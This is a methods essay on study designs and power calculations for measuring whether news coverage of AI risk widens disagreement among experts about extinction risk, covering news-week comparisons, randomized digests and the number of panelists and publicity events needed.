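An election, a war or a major sporting event can reduce coverage of AI without providing new evidence about it, which helps separate the effect of attention from the effect of evidence. Suppose labs publish similar incident reports in busy and quiet news weeks. A report gets 40 articles in a busy week and 100 in a quiet one, and disagreement among experts rises by 2% after reports in busy weeks and 5% after reports in quiet ones. Because the evidence is the same and only the coverage differs, the extra 60 articles would account for the additional 3 percentage points, or half a point for every ten articles.

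This method fails if labs time their reports around the news. A company with an alarming report might wait for a busy news week, which would make reports in busy weeks more alarming than those in quiet ones. An analyst should therefore use only reports whose publication dates were fixed in advance. The method is also weak if experts read the reports directly and ignore the newspapers, although it would be useful to know that they do.

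**Randomized exposure.** Researchers could send a weekly digest of AI-risk news to half of a panel for three months, and a digest on another subject to the rest. Chance would decide who received which digest, so the groups would not differ systematically in inside information, worry or willingness to answer. Colleagues share news, so assigning whole research groups would be better than assigning individuals.

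A third group could receive the technical reports behind the same stories, with no commentary or quotations from prominent people. If the digest divided experts and the reports didn't, the cause would be the way the press presented the evidence. But such a trial can only measure the effect of extra news on people who already see plenty, and it can't recreate a month when everybody is talking about the same thing.

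### How many experts, and how many events

A study also needs enough people to detect a change in disagreement. If the standard deviation of their answers rises by about a fifth, from 20 points to 24.4, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new standard deviation to the old one is 0.2. For answers that follow a bell curve, the logarithm of a sample's standard deviation has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{2(n-1)}$, where $n$ is the number of people. The difference between the logarithms for two separate samples of that size has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$.

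To have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, the change must be 2.8 times its standard error. So

$$n - 1 = \left(\frac{2.8}{0.2}\right)^2 = 196$$

and the study needs about 200 people in each wave.

A panel needs fewer people, because the same unusual people are in both waves and their effect largely cancels out. If people's answers in the two waves have a correlation of $r$, the standard error becomes $\sqrt{(1-r^2)/(n-1)}$. With a correlation of 0.8, a panel needs 36% of 196, or about 70 people. With a correlation of 0.5 it needs about 150, so a panel loses much of its advantage if careless answers lower the correlation.

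Most answers about extinction are low and a few are very high, so the standard deviation varies more from sample to sample than it would if the answers followed a bell curve. This multiplies the number of people needed by $(\kappa - 1)/2$, where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the extremes are, which equals 3 for a bell curve. If the answers to Grace's 2023 question follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) with the reported mean of 16.2% and standard deviation of 23 points, the kurtosis is about 4.9. A study with separate samples would then need about 380 people per wave.

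By this standard, the surveys before and after ChatGPT's release were too small. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 people that question in 2023 but only 149 in 2022. Given those sample sizes and how skewed the answers were, comparing the surveys would have had an 80% chance of detecting a change in the standard deviation only if it had risen by at least 27% or fallen by at least 21%. A 10% change would probably have been missed.

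Recruiting more experts gives a more precise figure for the spread of their views after Coxon's thread, but it doesn't make up for a shortage of events. Everyone on a panel lives through the same news at the same time, so adding people doesn't improve the estimate of what the spread would have been without the thread.

To see how much this matters, suppose the log of the standard deviation typically drifts by $\tau$ between waves for reasons unrelated to attention, and let $v$ be the sampling variance from having a limited number of panelists. If a study averages the change over $J$ separate bursts of publicity, its standard error is

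$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + v}{J}}$$

Adding panelists reduces $v$ but does not change $\tau$. The table uses a guessed drift of 0.15 and an assumed correlation of 0.8 between people's answers.

| Panelists | Standard error with one event | Events needed to detect a log ratio of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 5 |
| Unlimited | 0.15 | 5 |

Increasing the panel from 70 to 1,000 panelists reduces the number of events required by only one. The true number is about two higher in every row, because the researchers would have to estimate the drift from the same few events.

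AI risk has had perhaps two bursts of publicity on the largest scale, in the spring of 2023 and in September 2026. With two events and a drift of 0.15, even a panel of unlimited size could reliably detect only changes in the standard deviation of at least about a 35% rise or a 26% fall. Both bursts also came when AI was improving quickly.

Researchers could get more events by using smaller ones. Labs publish incident reports and safety evaluations throughout the year, and some get much more coverage than others. A panel that answered the same extinction question every month would cover dozens of these in a few years. Each would have a weaker effect than Coxon's thread, so the study would need more of them, but researchers could at least use the quiet months to estimate the drift.

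Randomly choosing which experts receive extra news also helps rule out other explanations, since the comparison group shows what would have happened over the same period without it. But a trial of one news digest shows the effect of that digest, which might have been unusually alarming or badly written. To learn about publicity in general, researchers would do better to test eight different digests on 800 experts than one digest on 8,000.
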